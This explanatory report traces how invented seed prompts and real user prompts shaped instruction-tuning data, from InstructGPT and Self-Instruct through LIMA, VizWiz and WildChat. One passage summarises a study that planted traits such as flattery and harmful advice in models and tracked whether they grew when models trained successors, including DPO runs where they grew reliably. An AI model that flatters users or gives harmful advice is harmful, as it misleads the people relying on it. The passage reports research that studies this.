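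*Structured Like a Language Model* (Magee, Arora and Munn, 2022) describes the contractors' prompts as a supplement to a starting set from customers. For the first model, the contractors' prompts came first. Customers then typed their prompts into a model trained on the contractors' prompts, so even these real prompts were not independent of the seed prompts. A customer whose task the model handled badly could go back to GPT-3, and that task would then be missing from the next training set.

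The main test had the same limitation, because its prompts also came from people using an earlier InstructGPT. None of these people had contributed training data, however. On these prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues recognized that the test probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated it with prompts that people had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

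### How the invented prompts differed from real ones

The contractors' prompts were much longer than the customers' but received much shorter answers. Lengths are in tokens and cover both the SFT training and validation examples.

| | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prompt length | 437 | 153 |
| Median prompt length | 324 | 67 |
| Mean length of the example answer | 38 | 88 |
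| Median length of the example answer | 18 | 39 |

Contractors wrote the example answers for both groups, so the difference in answer length must come mainly from the tasks in the prompts. The few-shot format probably explains much of it, since a prompt with four labeled tweets is long but its answer is one word.

It is hard to tell how long the contractors' prompts were apart from the few-shot ones. A quarter of all their prompts were 42 tokens or shorter. If half of their prompts were few-shot and all of those were long, the median of the other half would be 42, below the customers' median of 67. With a different split, it could be above the customers' median. The averages therefore reflect the form OpenAI gave its contractors to fill in much more than how people write when they invent a request.

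The difference in topics is easier to interpret. Contractors labeled 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of the reward model's prompts. A rough calculation suggests that the contractors wrote almost no sensitive prompts themselves. If every sensitive prompt in the reward model's set came from a customer, about 8.6% of customers' prompts were sensitive. At that rate, the few customers' prompts in the SFT set would alone make 1.0% of that set sensitive, slightly more than the actual 0.9%.

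This calculation assumes that customers' prompts were similar in both sets and that the contractors applied the label consistently. The second assumption is doubtful because OpenAI changed its labels during the project and did not apply every label to every prompt. Still, the gap is large. The contractors had passed a test on sensitive material, so they knew how to deal with it, but people who make up tasks for an employer may not think of sensitive requests or may prefer not to write them. The SFT stage gave the model very little practice with these requests, and customers' prompts supplied more at the later stages.

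The two sets were alike in other ways. About 26% of the prompts in each contained an explicit constraint, such as a limit on length. Prompts that gave the model a text to continue made up 17.9% of the SFT set and 15.5% of the reward-model set.

### From continuations to instructions

Ouyang and colleagues print sample prompts for both GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Comparing them shows how prompts for the same kind of task changed from text for the model to continue into requests.

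| Job | Sample prompt to GPT-3 | Sample prompt to InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying a text | A story about a second grader who asked what a passage means, ending where the plain version should begin | "Summarize this for a second-grade student:" |
| Listing ideas | "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." | "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" |
| Classifying a text | One tweet labeled negative, one labeled neutral, and one with the label missing | A request to rate how sarcastic a text is from 1 to 10 and explain the rating |
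| Writing | An essay outline on John von Neumann that breaks off after the first heading | A request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal |

The contrast is less sharp in the full lists. The GPT-3 samples include the plain request "Name some rare gems", and the InstructGPT samples include an unfinished sentence about a man who goes to the market every day. The samples are also fictional, modeled on what customers wrote, and the researchers may have picked clear ones. They give no figure for how many GPT-3 prompts were continuations, so the size of the change is unknown.

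The change may have happened because people adapted to the new model. Someone who can ask for a summary directly has little reason to make up a story about a second grader. Magee and colleagues describe how users of such systems learn a model's limits and change their writing to suit its strengths. But InstructGPT also did well on prompts written for GPT-3, so people didn't have to adapt.

Alternatively, different people may have been writing the prompts. The InstructGPT prompts came from customers who had chosen to try a test version, and they may already have preferred giving instructions. OpenAI was also still admitting people from the waitlist, so its customers in 2021 were not the same group as in 2020. Or the same customers may have used both models, sending half-written fiction to GPT-3 and requests to InstructGPT.

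Advice from OpenAI's staff may also have contributed. In a blog post about GPT-3, Mayne told users that many tasks needed no examples because the model already understood what they wanted.

Adaptation probably explains part of the change, because writing an instruction is much less work. Measuring it would require comparing the same customers' prompts before and after they switched models, as later research on ChatGPT users did by following individuals over time. OpenAI had the account records to do this, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Some customers may have kept prompting the old way out of habit.

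Some of the prompts counted as customers' may have originated with OpenAI. The Playground had a menu of ready-made prompts, called presets. Packt's *Working with presets* lists several, including "Chat", "Q&A", "Classification" and "Summarize for a 2nd grader", and Twilio recommended two of them to beginners. The sample GPT-3 prompt about the second grader is almost identical to Mayne's, which Mayne's post *OpenAI API Alchemy* shows in use in the Playground. Another of Mayne's demonstrations, a sarcastic chatbot named Marv who complains about converting kilograms to pounds, appears nearly word for word among the sample prompts to InstructGPT.

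The researchers who wrote the samples may have borrowed Marv and the second grader from the presets. It seems more likely that customers borrowed them, since the samples imitate real usage. If so, the usage logs included prompts invented by staff from the beginning, although removing near-duplicates would have caught some of the copies. The presets would then have influenced what users requested, but the evidence for this is a resemblance between a few texts, not a measurement.

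### The alternative of academic tasks

OpenAI could have used the academic tasks in FLAN and T0 instead of contractors. Those datasets were far larger, with 1.2 million examples in FLAN and 96 million in the version of T0 that OpenAI used.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model separately on about a million examples from each collection. They saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one whose answers their reward model scored highest. For FLAN, the scores stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped. Contractors then compared each model's answers to customers' prompts with those of the SFT model, which had no RL training.

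| Model | Share of comparisons won against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 26.8% |

In direct comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. When they rated answers on a scale from 1 to 7, the two academic models, trained on a million examples, did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good introductory text placed before each prompt. That text had won a contest between two of the researchers, who each spent an hour trying out ideas.

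The SFT model's result is a better measure of the prompts than InstructGPT's 73.4%, which includes the effect of RL. The SFT model learned from only 12,725 prompts, 89% of which contractors had invented, and it clearly beat models trained on about 80 times as many academic examples. So a developer with a cold start can get better results from a few thousand invented requests that resemble real use than from a huge collection of less realistic tasks.

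Ouyang and colleagues blame both the mismatch in topics and the smaller variety of requests in academic datasets. The contractors' labels for the reward-model data show what people used the API for. Generating text such as stories, advertisements and emails accounted for 45.6% of prompts, followed by general questions (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%), chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%), summarizing (4.2%), classification (3.5%), questions about a supplied text (2.6%) and extracting information (1.9%). The remaining 3.5% fit none of these categories.

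These shares come from people who were using an early InstructGPT, so they partly reflect what that model was good at. The test prompts came from the same source, which gave InstructGPT and the SFT model an advantage over FLAN and T0. The researchers checked for this problem in the comparison with GPT-3 by using prompts written for GPT-3. No such prompts existed for FLAN and T0 because no customers had been using them.

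The judges may have added to the advantage, since they came from the same group of contractors who had written the SFT model's example answers and could have favored their own style. This is less of a worry because the separate group of contractors had similar preferences in the main test.

### What OpenAI did not test

Ouyang and colleagues varied many parts of the training, including its length, the learning rate, and the amount of GPT-3's original training text they mixed in. They also trained reward models on the rankings of different groups of contractors. But they did not train a version without the contractors' prompts, so their results cannot show whether those prompts had a lasting effect on InstructGPT, or whether training on customers' prompts erased it.

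An imprint could have survived the RL stage even though that stage used no contractors' prompts. The researchers did not want the model to drift too far in pursuit of a high score, so they tied it to a version that had gone through SFT. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity they maximized included

r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, and π_RL and π_SFT are the probabilities that the model in training and the SFT version give to the answer. If both models give the answer the same probability, the logarithm is zero and the score doesn't change. If the model in training gives it ten times the probability, the score drops by β times the logarithm of 10. The researchers set β to 0.02. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with a β of 0, which removes the tie to the SFT version, or 2, which makes it very strong. The best recipe therefore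 kept the final model somewhat close to one that had learned mostly from invented prompts, which makes an imprint plausible but isn't evidence of one.

There is better evidence that the language of the data mattered. An automatic classifier found that 96% of the prompts were in English, and the researchers think the real share may have been 99% or more. They noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when someone wrote to it in another language. Asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, it wrote one in English but kept calling the frog "the groda", the Swedish word for frog. GPT-3 answered in Swedish, although again with writing assignments instead of a story, so the switch to English seems to have come from the later training. But this is only one hand-picked example, and customers also wrote mostly in English, so the contractors' prompts may not be responsible. OpenAI also acknowledged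 that training on English instructions biased the model toward the cultural values of English-speaking people.

InstructGPT's skill at answering questions about code is evidence on the other side, because none of the contractors were programmers, according to Andresen. Ouyang suspected that this skill came from the variety of ways customers used the model, which would make the real prompts more important than the seeds. OpenAI's announcement suggests another explanation. Fine-tuning used less than 2% as much computing power and data as pretraining, so it may mostly have brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had. In that case, the exact mix of prompts would matter less for what the model could do, though it could still affect the style and length of its answers.

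OpenAI had the data to test directly whether the source of the prompts had a lasting effect on a model's answers. It could have trained one SFT model on the 1,430 prompts from customers and another on 1,430 of the prompts from contractors, put both through the same later stages, and checked whether their answers still differed.

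## Small sets of seed prompts multiplied by models, 2022 to 2026

University researchers in 2022 lacked OpenAI's contractors and customers, so they had few instructions to train on apart from academic tasks. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 seed tasks and had a language model turn them into more than 52,000 instructions, at a cost of about $600. This method made instruction data affordable for almost anyone, but it also let the choices of one laboratory's staff influence tens of thousands of training examples.

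### How Self-Instruct works

The researchers and their labmates wrote the 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example. Of these, 25 were classification tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. The rest were more open, such as turning down a job offer by email or suggesting exercises to do at home.

The researchers generated tasks with the original GPT-3, so they gave it an unfinished list instead of a request. Under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks", they wrote eight numbered instructions and left the ninth blank. GPT-3 then added up to seven new ones. Six of the eight instructions came from the human-written seeds, and the other two came from tasks GPT-3 had generated earlier, which were included to add variety.

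GPT-3 then wrote examples for each new instruction, usually the input first and then the answer. This worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, the researchers had it choose the label first and then write an input to fit. SNLI's crowd workers had also written sentences to fit given labels, so this step could create similar shortcuts.

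A filter then removed instructions that were too similar to existing ones. It used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much two texts overlap in wording:

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Here m and n are the numbers of words in the two texts, and LCS, the length of their longest common subsequence, is the largest number of words that occur in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" share five words in order, so they score 10/13, or 0.77. Self-Instruct kept a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool. If the pool held only the first instruction, the second would have been rejected. "Compose some verses on the ocean" would have been accepted, although it asks for nearly the same thing as the first, because the filter compares wording rather than meaning and the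 two score only 0.17.

The surviving instructions joined the pool, and the cycle began again. It eventually produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct.

The instructions were varied in some respects. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of them. Many also shared little wording with even the most similar seed, though this was partly because the filter rejected close matches. Classification tasks made up 14% of the seeds and, by GPT-3's own sorting, 22% of the generated instructions.

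### How far the seeds steer the result

Wang and colleagues state that the seeds steer what the model generates. They say that including coding tasks in the list makes the model more likely to generate coding tasks, and that more varied seeds lead to more varied and better data. They present this as a reason to choose the seeds carefully, not as a measured result.

The method's design probably gives the seeds a strong influence on the generated tasks. Because GPT-3 could add at most seven tasks to a list, it needed at least 7,500 lists to produce the final set. Each list contained six seeds, so the average seed appeared more than 250 times. The true number is higher because the filter discarded many instructions. Showing the seeds so often keeps the generated tasks close to what people wrote, but it also gives the model many chances to copy any quirk in the seeds.

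Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the generated data raised its score on a collection of academic tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model. The researchers also wrote 252 instructions based on everyday uses such as email and social media. On these, the fine-tuned model gave acceptable answers 5 percentage points less often than the early InstructGPT model.

The second test may have favored the new model because members of the team that wrote the seeds also wrote the test instructions and judged the answers. The average seed had a ROUGE-L score of 0.34 with the most similar everyday instruction, compared with 0.21 for the academic tasks. The higher score could reflect shared habits, or just the short, everyday wording of both sets.

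On the everyday instructions, the gains from adding more data from the same seeds nearly leveled off after 16,000 generated instructions. On the academic tasks, they did so after a few hundred. At that stage, better answers helped more than additional prompts of the same kind. Having a stronger OpenAI model rewrite the answers improved the result by another 10 percentage points.

### Alpaca, Dolly and later recipes

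Stanford researchers applied the recipe to Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023. The result, Alpaca, was trained on 52,000 examples generated from the same 175 seeds. The team generated them with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions, instead of the original GPT-3. Alpaca's data could therefore carry the habits of both the researchers who wrote the seeds and the people who had supplied OpenAI's training data. *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) notes that much of Alpaca's data was inaccurate or irrelevant, and that another team got equal or better results from a filtered set of 9,000 examples.

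In April 2023 Databricks, a data software company, released Dolly, which was trained on about 15,000 prompts and answers written by more than 5,000 of its employees. The company asked them for several of the task types that Ouyang and colleagues had listed for OpenAI's customers, such as brainstorming and summarizing. The task types therefore came indirectly from real usage, while the employees supplied the subjects and wording. With so many writers, one person's habits should matter less than in Alpaca's seeds, but habits common among a software company's staff could still show. Dolly and Alpaca started from different pretrained models, so comparing their answers would not reveal the effect of the prompts.

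*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes several later methods that also expand a small set of seeds. WizardLM has a model rewrite instructions to make them harder, for example by adding constraints. CodecLM reduces each seed to a description of its task type, subject and difficulty, then generates new examples from that description. In Autodata, from 2026, an AI agent creates, evaluates and revises the data, and an outer loop improves the agent.

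### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough, and the choice of seeds can't matter much for what the model is able to do.

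To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, without any RL.

| Source of the prompts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology questions | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other questions | 200 |
| wikiHow article titles | 200 |
| Story ideas from a Reddit forum | 150 |
| Academic language tasks | 50 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 |

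People had written most of these prompts for other people, not for training. Reusing such posts is one way around a cold start when the wanted behavior resembles something people already do for each other. The researchers kept the style of the answers uniform by filtering out forum answers that were too short, too long or used the first person, and by writing their own answers in the tone of a helpful assistant.

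Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also usually beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Of 50 LIMA answers examined more closely, 88% met the requirements of the prompt. The training set contained an example with a related format for 43 of the 50 prompts. The researchers added 13 more prompts without a related example to the remaining 7, and LIMA failed on 20% of these 20 prompts. This is fairly close to the 12% failure rate on the original 50, although the sample is small.

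The test prompts were not fully independent of the training prompts. A second group of the researchers wrote 230 of the 300, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the two groups led to shared assumptions visible in the data. The test therefore shows that 1,000 examples can prepare a model for requests that similar people invent, but it is weaker evidence about requests from the public.

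Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of prompts does matter. They trained smaller models on 2,000 examples from either Stack Exchange, where the prompts vary widely, or wikiHow, where nearly all ask how to do something. ChatGPT rated the Stack Exchange model's answers significantly higher. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a test of prompt variety, though they note that the sites also differ in other ways.

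The hypothesis also allows the examples to strongly influence a model's style. If fine-tuning mainly selects a format, whoever writes the examples largely decides that format. LIMA used many example answers that begin by acknowledging the question, because early experiments suggested that this improved the model's performance. The hypothesis implies that such choices have little effect on what a model knows, but they can still affect how it writes.

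### Right answers and preferred answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim about abilities. They trained one copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and other copies on 1,000 examples of either school mathematics or questions that require several steps, such as naming the father of the artist who had the most-streamed song of a given year. They scored the answers for correctness and also had GPT-4o choose between them.

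| Test | Measure | LIMA's examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics | Preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | Correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions | Preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

When GPT-4o judged answers on mathematics, it overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong more often, because LIMA's examples had taught that model to write like a chatbot. Preference comparisons, like the main one in LIMA, can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

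The researchers also classified the mistakes of models trained on different amounts of task data. Formatting mistakes leveled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Across several model families, performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the data would raise performance by about 19%, and each further doubling would do the same until the curve approached its ceiling. The pattern was less regular for instruction following, one of the tasks closest to ordinary chat, where the training data included Dolly's.

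The task models had an advantage because their training examples came from the same datasets as the test questions and taught them to break a problem into smaller questions. The gap of 32 percentage points in mathematics therefore measures the combined benefit of matching the topic, the reasoning method and the answer format. It could mean that the model gained a new ability or that it learned to use an old one more reliably, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the conclusion that more of it helps.

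The two sets of results conflict less than the dispute suggests. LIMA measured how much people liked answers to open-ended requests, and a small, varied set of examples was enough to do fairly well. Raghavendra and colleagues measured correct answers to narrow tasks, where the topic of the examples made a large difference. A developer with a cold start can probably teach the form of a new behavior with a few hundred examples. If the behavior also requires difficult reasoning, seeds on the wrong topics are likely to leave the model much worse at it, even when its answers look good.

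### Whether an imprint grows over generations

When models write training data for later models, the first model's traits could fade, persist or grow with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by giving models particular traits and tracking those traits through repeated training. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

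The researchers planted seven traits, including superstitious optimism, flattery, cynicism about human nature and a tendency to give harmful advice. In the basic experiment, they used a small set of examples to give a model one of these traits. The model then answered questions about personal dilemmas, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. They trained the next copy on that copy's answers, and so on. Only the written answers passed from one generation to the next.

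GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait on a scale up to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's. Amplification was rare. Traits mostly held steady when there were enough answers per generation, in one case for 20 generations, and often faded when there were fewer. In a related experiment, models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, and only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

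The few exceptions in the basic experiment were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but faded almost completely when it learned from 26. The researchers reran the 24-example case ten times from the same first model, changing only the random numbers used in later rounds, and the growth never recurred. Flattery grew again in 5 of 10 such reruns. When they retrained the first model as well, neither trait grew in any rerun. Strong amplification also tended to ruin the text, and one model trained for optimism produced almost nothing but lucky emojis.

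Traits did grow reliably under a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give preferred answers and less likely to give rejected ones. The researchers always treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, which pushed a trait in the same direction every round. They also kept training the same model from round to round. This setup simulates a company repeatedly updating a chatbot on feedback from users who like the trait. When the researchers restarted from the original model in each round, the growth mostly disappeared.

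Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) reached a less reassuring result in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They followed a bias that the model already had rather than planting one. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then had it write new biographies to train on for five rounds. They measured bias by testing how well the model identified the professions of men and women from real biographies. Their score averages the squared difference between men and women over all professions, so large differences count most.

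The score was 13.18 after training on the human-written biographies. The table shows the results of the later runs, in which the model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography or wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones.

| Starting point of each round | How the model wrote biographies | Highest score | Score after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous round's model | Continued a real opening | 20.37 | 19.38 |
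| The previous round's model | Followed three examples | 18.82 | 13.45 |
| The same model every time | Continued a real opening | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| The same model every time | Followed three examples | 19.66 | 18.90 |

Bias rose in all four setups, but it didn't compound steadily. With a restart in every round and real openings, it jumped to 17.51 in the first round and then fluctuated between 14 and 18. In the setup that ended at 13.45, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would give, so the recovery in bias may just reflect the model's overall decline. Training on the human-written biographies also raised the bias score, from 10.32 to 13.18, so human-written text can strengthen a bias too.

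A plausible explanation for the disagreement between the two studies is where each trait came from. Restarting the model can't explain it, since bias also rose in the biography experiment when every round began from the same model. Roe and colleagues' original model lacked the planted trait, so the training data had to teach it again to each fresh copy. The biography model already associated certain professions with men or women before it was trained on the synthetic biographies, which could add to that bias. Roe and colleagues mention a theoretical result from 2024 that is consistent with this explanation, in which repeated training always strengthens biases that a model starts with. But the studies also used different models and measures, and a modest rise would not have met the 15-point threshold for amplification.

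If this explanation is right, the seed writers' odd habits would tend to persist or fade, but any that the generating model also has could grow. Neither study tested this for prompts. Roe and colleagues used prepared questions in the basic experiment, so the topics of the requests could not drift, whereas in Self-Instruct the model writes the requests too.

### Ways to diversify the seeds

Some researchers try to limit the influence of a small seed set by replacing seeds as they go. Kim and colleagues gave each seed a score:

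seed score = new instructions kept / new instructions generated

A seed's score is the share of the instructions it helped generate that the filter has kept, so a seed with 21 of 25 kept scores 0.84. If the next list yields five instructions and the filter keeps four, the score becomes 25/30, or 0.83. The system drops low-scoring seeds and replaces them with generated instructions from the batches that caused the largest adjustments to the model during training. Kim and colleagues also loosened the ROUGE-L limit from 0.7 to 0.85, which cut the share of discarded instructions from about half to about a fifth, and mixed different kinds of instruction in each training batch.

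The system needed 36% fewer calls to OpenAI's model to collect 10,000 instructions. The trained model improved only slightly, averaging 46.9 on four tests, compared with 46.1 for the original Self-Instruct. The paper reports a gain of 5.2%, which matches the average of the relative gains on the four tests. Most of that comes from one test, on which the model's win rate against GPT-4 went from 4.6% to 5.4%. These results combine all the changes, so they don't show what replacing the seeds contributed. Seeds also score higher when they lead to new wording, whether or not anyone would make such a request.

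*METASYNTH* (Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2025) used real documents as seeds to generate articles about finance and biomedicine for further pretraining. Claude 3 Sonnet directed several copies of itself in roles such as a subject expert and a reviewer who checked that each article differed from earlier ones. After every few articles, the system looked for new seed documents that were close in meaning to the latest articles but had different topic labels. The researchers compared this method with starting from keywords that the model had made up, and with a fixed prompt containing five real documents.

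One of their measures of diversity is the compression ratio, which is the text's original size divided by its size after a standard compression program shrinks it. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower ratio means greater variety.

| Source of the text | Compression ratio, finance | Compression ratio, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt with real documents | 3.67 | 3.47 |
| MetaSynth, invented keywords | 3.44 | 3.15 |
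| MetaSynth, real seed documents | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| Real web pages | 2.74 | 2.67 |

In finance, the real seed documents closed about 56% of the gap between the fixed prompt and real web pages, while invented keywords closed 24%. The two kinds of seed differed much less in biomedicine, and the keywords did slightly better in finance on two other measures. The fixed prompt also contained real documents but produced the most repetitive text, so realistic seeds are not enough if the generator always receives them in the same way.

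Further pretraining on MetaSynth's articles and on instructions derived from them raised a Mistral model's average score from 63.4 to 66.0 on finance tests and from 52.9 to 60.2 on biomedical ones. But the finance articles still covered subjects such as cryptocurrency and sustainable investing too often. Riaz and colleagues suspect this bias came from Claude's training, in which case better seeds can only partly correct it.

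The topics of web pages offer a much larger supply of seeds. *NEUROGRAF v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes a family of Romanian language models whose instruction data started from about 100,000 topics. Rotaru extracted these topics from the titles in Romanian web addresses, such as one about the right to paid leave. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, expanded each topic into a short article, then wrote the user's request and the answer. Together with some examples written without seeds, this produced 178,502 training conversations.

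Topic coverage was uneven despite the large number of seeds. Personal advice about relationships accounted for 10,656 of the conversations, or 6%, while economics and finance were thinly covered. Rotaru had set no quotas, so the imbalance could have come from the web, the choice of titles or the generator. The topics were at least ones that Romanians write about, which may not be true of topics in instructions translated from English.

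The web titles supplied subjects for the training conversations but not their form, and early versions of the models learned a habit from that form. After giving a short factual answer, a model kept its later answers short even when the user asked for a long text. The same request in a new conversation got a much longer answer. Rotaru attributes this to training conversations that each contained only one type of task. Rotaru added conversations that switch between types, but did not train a comparison model without them to measure the effect.

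## Invented prompts compared with real ones, 2018 to 2026

Researchers who built the first systems that people could talk to had no users to learn from. From the 1970s on, some of them had volunteers type requests to what seemed to be a computer, while a hidden person, the wizard, worked out what each volunteer wanted and did it, for example by writing a database query. The volunteers' requests and the wizard's actions could then serve as training data. This method is called Wizard of Oz collection. The researchers hid the wizard because people adjust their language to the listener and may write differently to a machine.

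De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, recommend this method for escaping what they call a chicken and egg problem. Their standard is ecological validity, or how well a study's findings hold in naturally occurring situations. Ideally, researchers would find people who need help with a task, record them working with a wizard, train a model on the recordings, and have the same kind of people judge it. This is expensive, and most early collections contained only tens or hundreds of utterances. Later projects needed far more data for deep learning and took shortcuts to get it. De Vries and colleagues describe five common faults in the resulting benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers train and compare models.

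| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Synthetic language | CFQ has computer-generated questions. One asks whether a man's sibling married one person, influenced another, and influenced a film's art director, director and executive producer. |
| Artificial task | In Room2Room, people give a robot turn-by-turn directions to a random spot in a building. The owner of a household robot would more likely tell it what to fetch. |
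| No prospective users | For Spider, 11 computer science students wrote questions about 200 databases from which they needed nothing. Some questions read like translated database code. |
| Scripts and priming | MultiWOZ gave its users scripts. One user, told to look for Chinese food in the south, wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". |
| Single questions | Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, but each stands alone, without any follow-up. |

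Scripts also limit what can happen in a conversation. A hotel search in MultiWOZ never takes more than two attempts, because the script supplies an alternative that works. De Vries and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the faults and say it is unclear how much the faults distort research results. Pairs of datasets for the same task, one with invented questions and one with real ones, give a better idea of the distortion.

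### Questions from people who want the answer

SQuAD and Natural Questions both test whether a model can find an answer in a Wikipedia text. For SQuAD, crowd workers read a paragraph, wrote questions about it and highlighted the answers. For Natural Questions, researchers took searches from Google's logs, and crowd workers looked for the answers in Wikipedia. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) uses the term "information-seeking" for questions like those searches, from people who want an answer they don't have yet.

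People who don't know the answer to a question can't know whether a given page contains it. According to *ReQA* (2019), only about 36% of the examples in Natural Questions have a short answer in the Wikipedia article. About a third of the questions in SQuAD's second version also have no answer, but crowd workers deliberately wrote those to be confusing.

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on both. The scores measure, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

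| Trained on | Score on SQuAD | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (invented questions) | 75.6 | 48.7 |
| Natural Questions (real questions) | 53.5 | 73.5 |

The model trained on invented questions scored 25 points lower on real questions than the model trained on real ones. On SQuAD, whose questions are invented, the model trained on real questions scored 22 points lower than the one trained on SQuAD. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training and test data, whichever of the two is invented. None of the three other datasets in the study prepared the model for real searches as well as SQuAD did.

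Real questions can also contain shortcuts. When Sen and Saffari cut each test question to its first word, the model for Natural Questions still scored 50.3, while the SQuAD model scored 22.8. A first word such as "who" or "when" narrows the possible answers to people or dates, which may be enough to find the answer in a short passage.

*Beat the AI* (2020) reports a much smaller loss. BERT models trained on questions that crowd workers had written to defeat an older model scored up to 69.8 on Natural Questions, and training on an equal number of SQuAD questions worked about as well. Sen and Saffari's test included questions with no answer in the passage, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, a researcher who looked only at invented questions would have overestimated the field's progress. By January 2021, several models had beaten humans on SQuAD, but the best were still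 behind humans on Natural Questions.

The contrast is stronger for questions about images. The VQA dataset was designed partly with blind people in mind, but its questions came from sighted crowd workers who were asked to stump a "smart robot". *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead used questions from blind people who had photographed something with a phone app and asked about it aloud, usually to get an answer from another person. Its final dataset has 31,173 questions.

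The most common question was "What is this?", and about a fifth of the questions required reading text in the photo. Some recordings started late, which produced questions such as "oven set to thanks?". About 28% of the questions had no answer in the photo, often because it was blurred or missed the object. The typical question was five words long, much as in the invented datasets, so comparing lengths would not have revealed these differences.

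Three models trained on VQA scored about 0.14 out of 1 on VizWiz. After training on VizWiz they scored about 0.47, compared with 0.75 for humans. The initial scores were low partly because the models could only choose from the 3,000 most common answers in VQA, and just 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz were on that list.

One model's accuracy rose from 0.137 to 0.465 when its designers' method was applied to VizWiz data alone. About three quarters of that gain came from unanswerable questions, which made up 35% of the test and on which accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.81. The sighted workers could see the picture they were asking about, so training on their questions did little to teach a model when to give up. The poor photos also contributed to the gap.

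### What people typed once chatbots existed

Chatbots made it possible to collect real prompts on a large scale, but companies rarely publish their usage logs. To obtain logs for *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) paid to offer free chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Users needed no account but had to agree to have their conversations collected and published. The public dataset has about 1.04 million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses.

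The researchers compared it with five other datasets. The last column gives the share of users' messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic.

| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Mean length in tokens | Languages | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A model | 20 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 110 | 1 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowd contributors | 33 | 11 | 0.53% |
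| ShareGPT | Users who chose to share their chats | 94 | 41 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a site for comparing chatbots | 70 | 65 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of the free chatbots | 296 | 68 | 6.05% |

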